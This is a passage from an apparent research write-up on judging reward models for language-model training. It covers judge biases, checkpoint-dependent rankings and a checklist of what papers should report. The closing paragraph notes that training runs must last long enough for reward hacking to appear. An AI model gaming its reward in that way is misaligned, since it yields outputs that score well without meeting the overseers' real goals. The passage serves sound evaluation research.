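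If each setting were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur 7% of the time. The gold model was a direct judge from the same model family as the direct proxies and was trained by the same method, so it may have scored responses similarly. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Training used online DPO, which learns from pairs of fresh outputs but is not a policy-gradient method, so the result may not carry over.

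In the same study, the ranking of two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges depends on which checkpoints are compared. The policy trained with a specially trained judge peaked at 803 on the gold model's rating scale, higher than the peak of the policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge. But it had fallen to 501 by the final checkpoint, at step 460, below the other policy's 542.

### What a paper should report

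The most useful item is a table with one row per reward model, giving the gain from every run and the value of each property. From such tables a reader can recalculate any correlation, remove a failed policy, or test a new property without training anything. The paper should also include:

- The source of the output pairs, the number of pairs, and who or what labelled them. On-policy and off-policy accuracy can order the same reward models differently.
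- Both kinds of correlation, with intervals, and with and without any failed policies.
- Regret beside the regret of a random choice, and the margin by which the chosen reward model came first.
- The family and training data of each reward model, so that readers can judge how many independent cases there are.
- The initial policy, algorithm, reward scale and checkpoint, with results for at least two initial policies.

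If the researchers tried several properties, they should list them all and test the best one on reward models that were not used to choose it. A developer with a shortlist of reward models can measure the gains instead of predicting them, by briefly training their own policy with each candidate. Each run must be long enough for reward hacking to show.
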